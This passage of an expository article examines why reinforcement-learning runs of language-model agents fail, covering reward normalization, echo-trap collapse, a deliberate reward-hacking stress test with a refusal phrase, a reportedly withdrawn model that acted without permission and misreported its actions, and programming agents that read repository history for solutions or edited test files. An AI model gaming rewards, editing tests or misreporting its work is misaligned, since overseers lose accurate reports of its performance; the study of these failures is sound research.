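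Verma blames correlations between the terms. A constructed example with two responses shows how normalizing each term separately can erase the signal. One response is right and has a search penalty of 0.03, and the other is wrong and has a penalty of 0.01. Simply adding the terms gives rewards of 0.97 and −0.01, which clearly favor the right answer. Separate normalization turns the correctness terms into +1 and −1 and the penalty terms into −1 and +1. With equal weights, both responses get an advantage of zero, so the update doesn't favor the right answer even though nothing is wrong with the terms themselves.

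In these runs, the number of turns (rounds of searching and reading) per question jumped about 15 updates before the reward fell. Verma recommends saving a checkpoint and stepping in when the count passes 1.5 times its normal level, though he calls the threshold a rule of thumb. It would have raised a false alarm in at least one healthy run. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Huawei, describes a programming agent whose average rose from 46.6 turns to 83.1 during training, while its score on a standard test rose from 64.0% to 70.4%. A sudden jump may still be a better warning than gradual growth.

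Some of Verma's failures had nothing to do with the reward or the optimizer. The agent did badly on questions that required several searches because the program cut it off after too few turns, though he first blamed the model. Raising the limit to four turns gained about 15 percentage points. In another project, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on real software bugs stopped improving even after Verma stabilized the run. Nearly every attempt failed, so most groups of attempts gave no training signal, and he concluded that the task was beyond the model.

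### Templates and the echo trap

*RAGEN* (2025), a study of agents that act over several turns, describes a form of collapse it calls an *echo trap*, in which agents reason in varied ways early in training and later repeat fixed phrases. The spread of rewards and the entropy often became unstable before the average reward fell. Spikes in the gradient norm followed, at step 170 in a simple choice task, step 110 in a box-pushing puzzle and step 90 in a grid-navigation game, and recovery was unlikely after that. *RAGEN* also notes that entropy should decline steadily when learning goes well, so whether a fall in entropy is a warning depends on how it falls.

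Researchers disagree about which kind of failure this is. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, describes the trap as a loop in which the policy stops exploring and reward variance and entropy drop together. Those symptoms suggest an optimizer problem, but the survey traces the root cause to the reward, which gives as much credit to lucky successes as to sound reasoning and so encourages agents to skip steps or invent them. The logs are consistent with both explanations. To choose between them, someone would have to grade the reasoning separately, or improve the reward while keeping the optimizer fixed.

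The follow-up, *RAGEN-2* (2026), argues that entropy is a poor indicator of this kind of collapse. Reward variance correlated only weakly with entropy (−0.14), but more strongly with task success (0.63). When rewards hardly vary within a prompt, regularization dominates the update, and keeping entropy high does not restore the signal from the task. The paper proposes training on the prompts whose rewards vary most.

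A small example shows how entropy can mislead. Suppose there are eight equally common prompts and eight possible templates. One policy gives each prompt its own template, and another picks a template at random whatever the prompt. *Mutual information* measures how much the response depends on the prompt:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of responses over all prompts and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average entropy for a given prompt.

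| Policy | Entropy for a given prompt | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One template per prompt | 0 | 2.08 |
| Random template | 2.08 | 0 |

An engineer who tracks entropy would worry about the first policy, yet only the second ignores its input.

Reward variance is also ambiguous. With pass-or-fail rewards it equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, so it automatically rises with success while $p$ is below one half. This may account for part of the 0.63. Variance falls when a policy masters its tasks. In Huawei's successful run, the share of groups with no variation rose from 44.7% to 51.4% because there were more tasks that the agent solved on every attempt.

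### A template that earns the highest reward

The cause is known in the template runs of *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* because the researchers built it in. Their models are given an image and a question, and either answer or refuse. As a stress test, the researchers set the reward to +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. A policy that maximizes this reward repeats the phrase whatever the image shows.

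The researchers trained models with three algorithms on this reward and had a much larger model judge how many responses were hacks.

| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. The ranges for RLOO and GRPO cover all the model sizes tested.

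The paper recommends GRPO when the reward is in doubt, on the grounds that its normalization dilutes extreme rewards. It does so in a group of eight with one copy of the phrase, where RLOO gives the copy an advantage of 6 and GRPO gives it about 2.6. But at 2 billion parameters GRPO was also the slowest to raise the reward, so it may only have been at an earlier stage of the same process. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would show whether GRPO makes the exploit less likely or only delays it. Normalization cannot be the full explanation, since DAPO normalizes in the same way and did as badly as RLOO on the small model.

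Changing the reward had a clearer effect. With a less extreme reward that scored only a response's form and favoured refusal, 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's responses were hacks, and average response quality fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale. When the reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer, hacks fell to 25.5% and quality rose by 0.21.

### Failed runs at large laboratories

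A laboratory may announce a failure before it knows the cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI withdrew a model that followed instructions poorly, acted without permission and misreported what it had done. The company said it would look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. In choosing the second step, it is already treating the reward as at least part of the problem.

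In the Huawei report, Du and colleagues examine three failed runs of programming agents. These agents work inside a *harness*, software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. In one run, the validation score fell from 0.556 to 0.150. Only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the tests, and the researchers traced the fault to how the tasks were set up. An engineer who saw only the score might have suspected the policy instead. If every attempt that didn't reach the tests scored zero, an unchanged policy would have scored about 0.19, so those attempts would account for most of the drop.

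In another run, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the harness could not parse the format in which the model wrote its commands. By the end of the third run, attempts also lasted about one turn, but there the policy had changed. It had stopped issuing commands and instead wrote them as code samples in its prose. The average number of turns was about the same in both cases, so the researchers could tell the two causes apart only by reading the attempts.

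The third run lasted 29 logged steps, and the report compares the average of the first five with that of the last five.

| Measurement | First five steps | Last five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.351 | 0.050 |
| Turns per attempt | 18.9 | 0.96 |
| Entropy | 0.134 | 0.230 |
| KL term in the loss | 0.0046 | 0.130 |
| Agreement between generator and trainer | 0.995 | 0.970 |
| Gradient norm | 0.31 | 0.034 |

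Reward on held-out tasks also fell, from 0.230 to 0.014, so by the usual test this would be an optimizer failure. But the symptoms differ from those in Verma's first entropy run and in the echo trap. Entropy rose, and the gradient norm ended lower, with no reliable trend. Once nearly every attempt in a group failed, the advantages shrank towards zero and the KL penalty dominated the update.

The cause remains unresolved. Agreement between the generator and the trainer dropped to 0.851 at step 22, and a mismatch of that kind can destroy a run. But a policy that has drifted far from its starting point can also make the two engines disagree more. Du and colleagues say their evidence does not settle whether the mismatch or the drift came first. The order of events is slight evidence against the mismatch as the trigger, because the number of turns had already halved by step 17 and agreement fell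 below 0.95 only at step 21, though a smaller mismatch could still have done damage earlier.

The usual logs would not have revealed every fault in the training system either. To fix the mismatch, the same researchers had the trainer replay the generator's choices of sub-network, but a bug shifted every choice by one token. The correlation between the trainer's and generator's probabilities fell from 0.995 without the fix to 0.750 with the faulty fix, while the system appeared to work normally. They found the bug by checking the replayed choices against the ones the model itself made, and correcting it raised the correlation to 0.999.

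The rewards in this project were also faulty. Before the researchers added defences, agents read the repository's history, which could contain the solution, in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, and edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4%. In about 2.5% of the tasks inspected, the grader applied the reference solution itself. If that made every attempt pass, those tasks gave the agent nothing to exploit and provided no learning signal for GRPO, but the average reward would still have overstated the quality of the agent's work.
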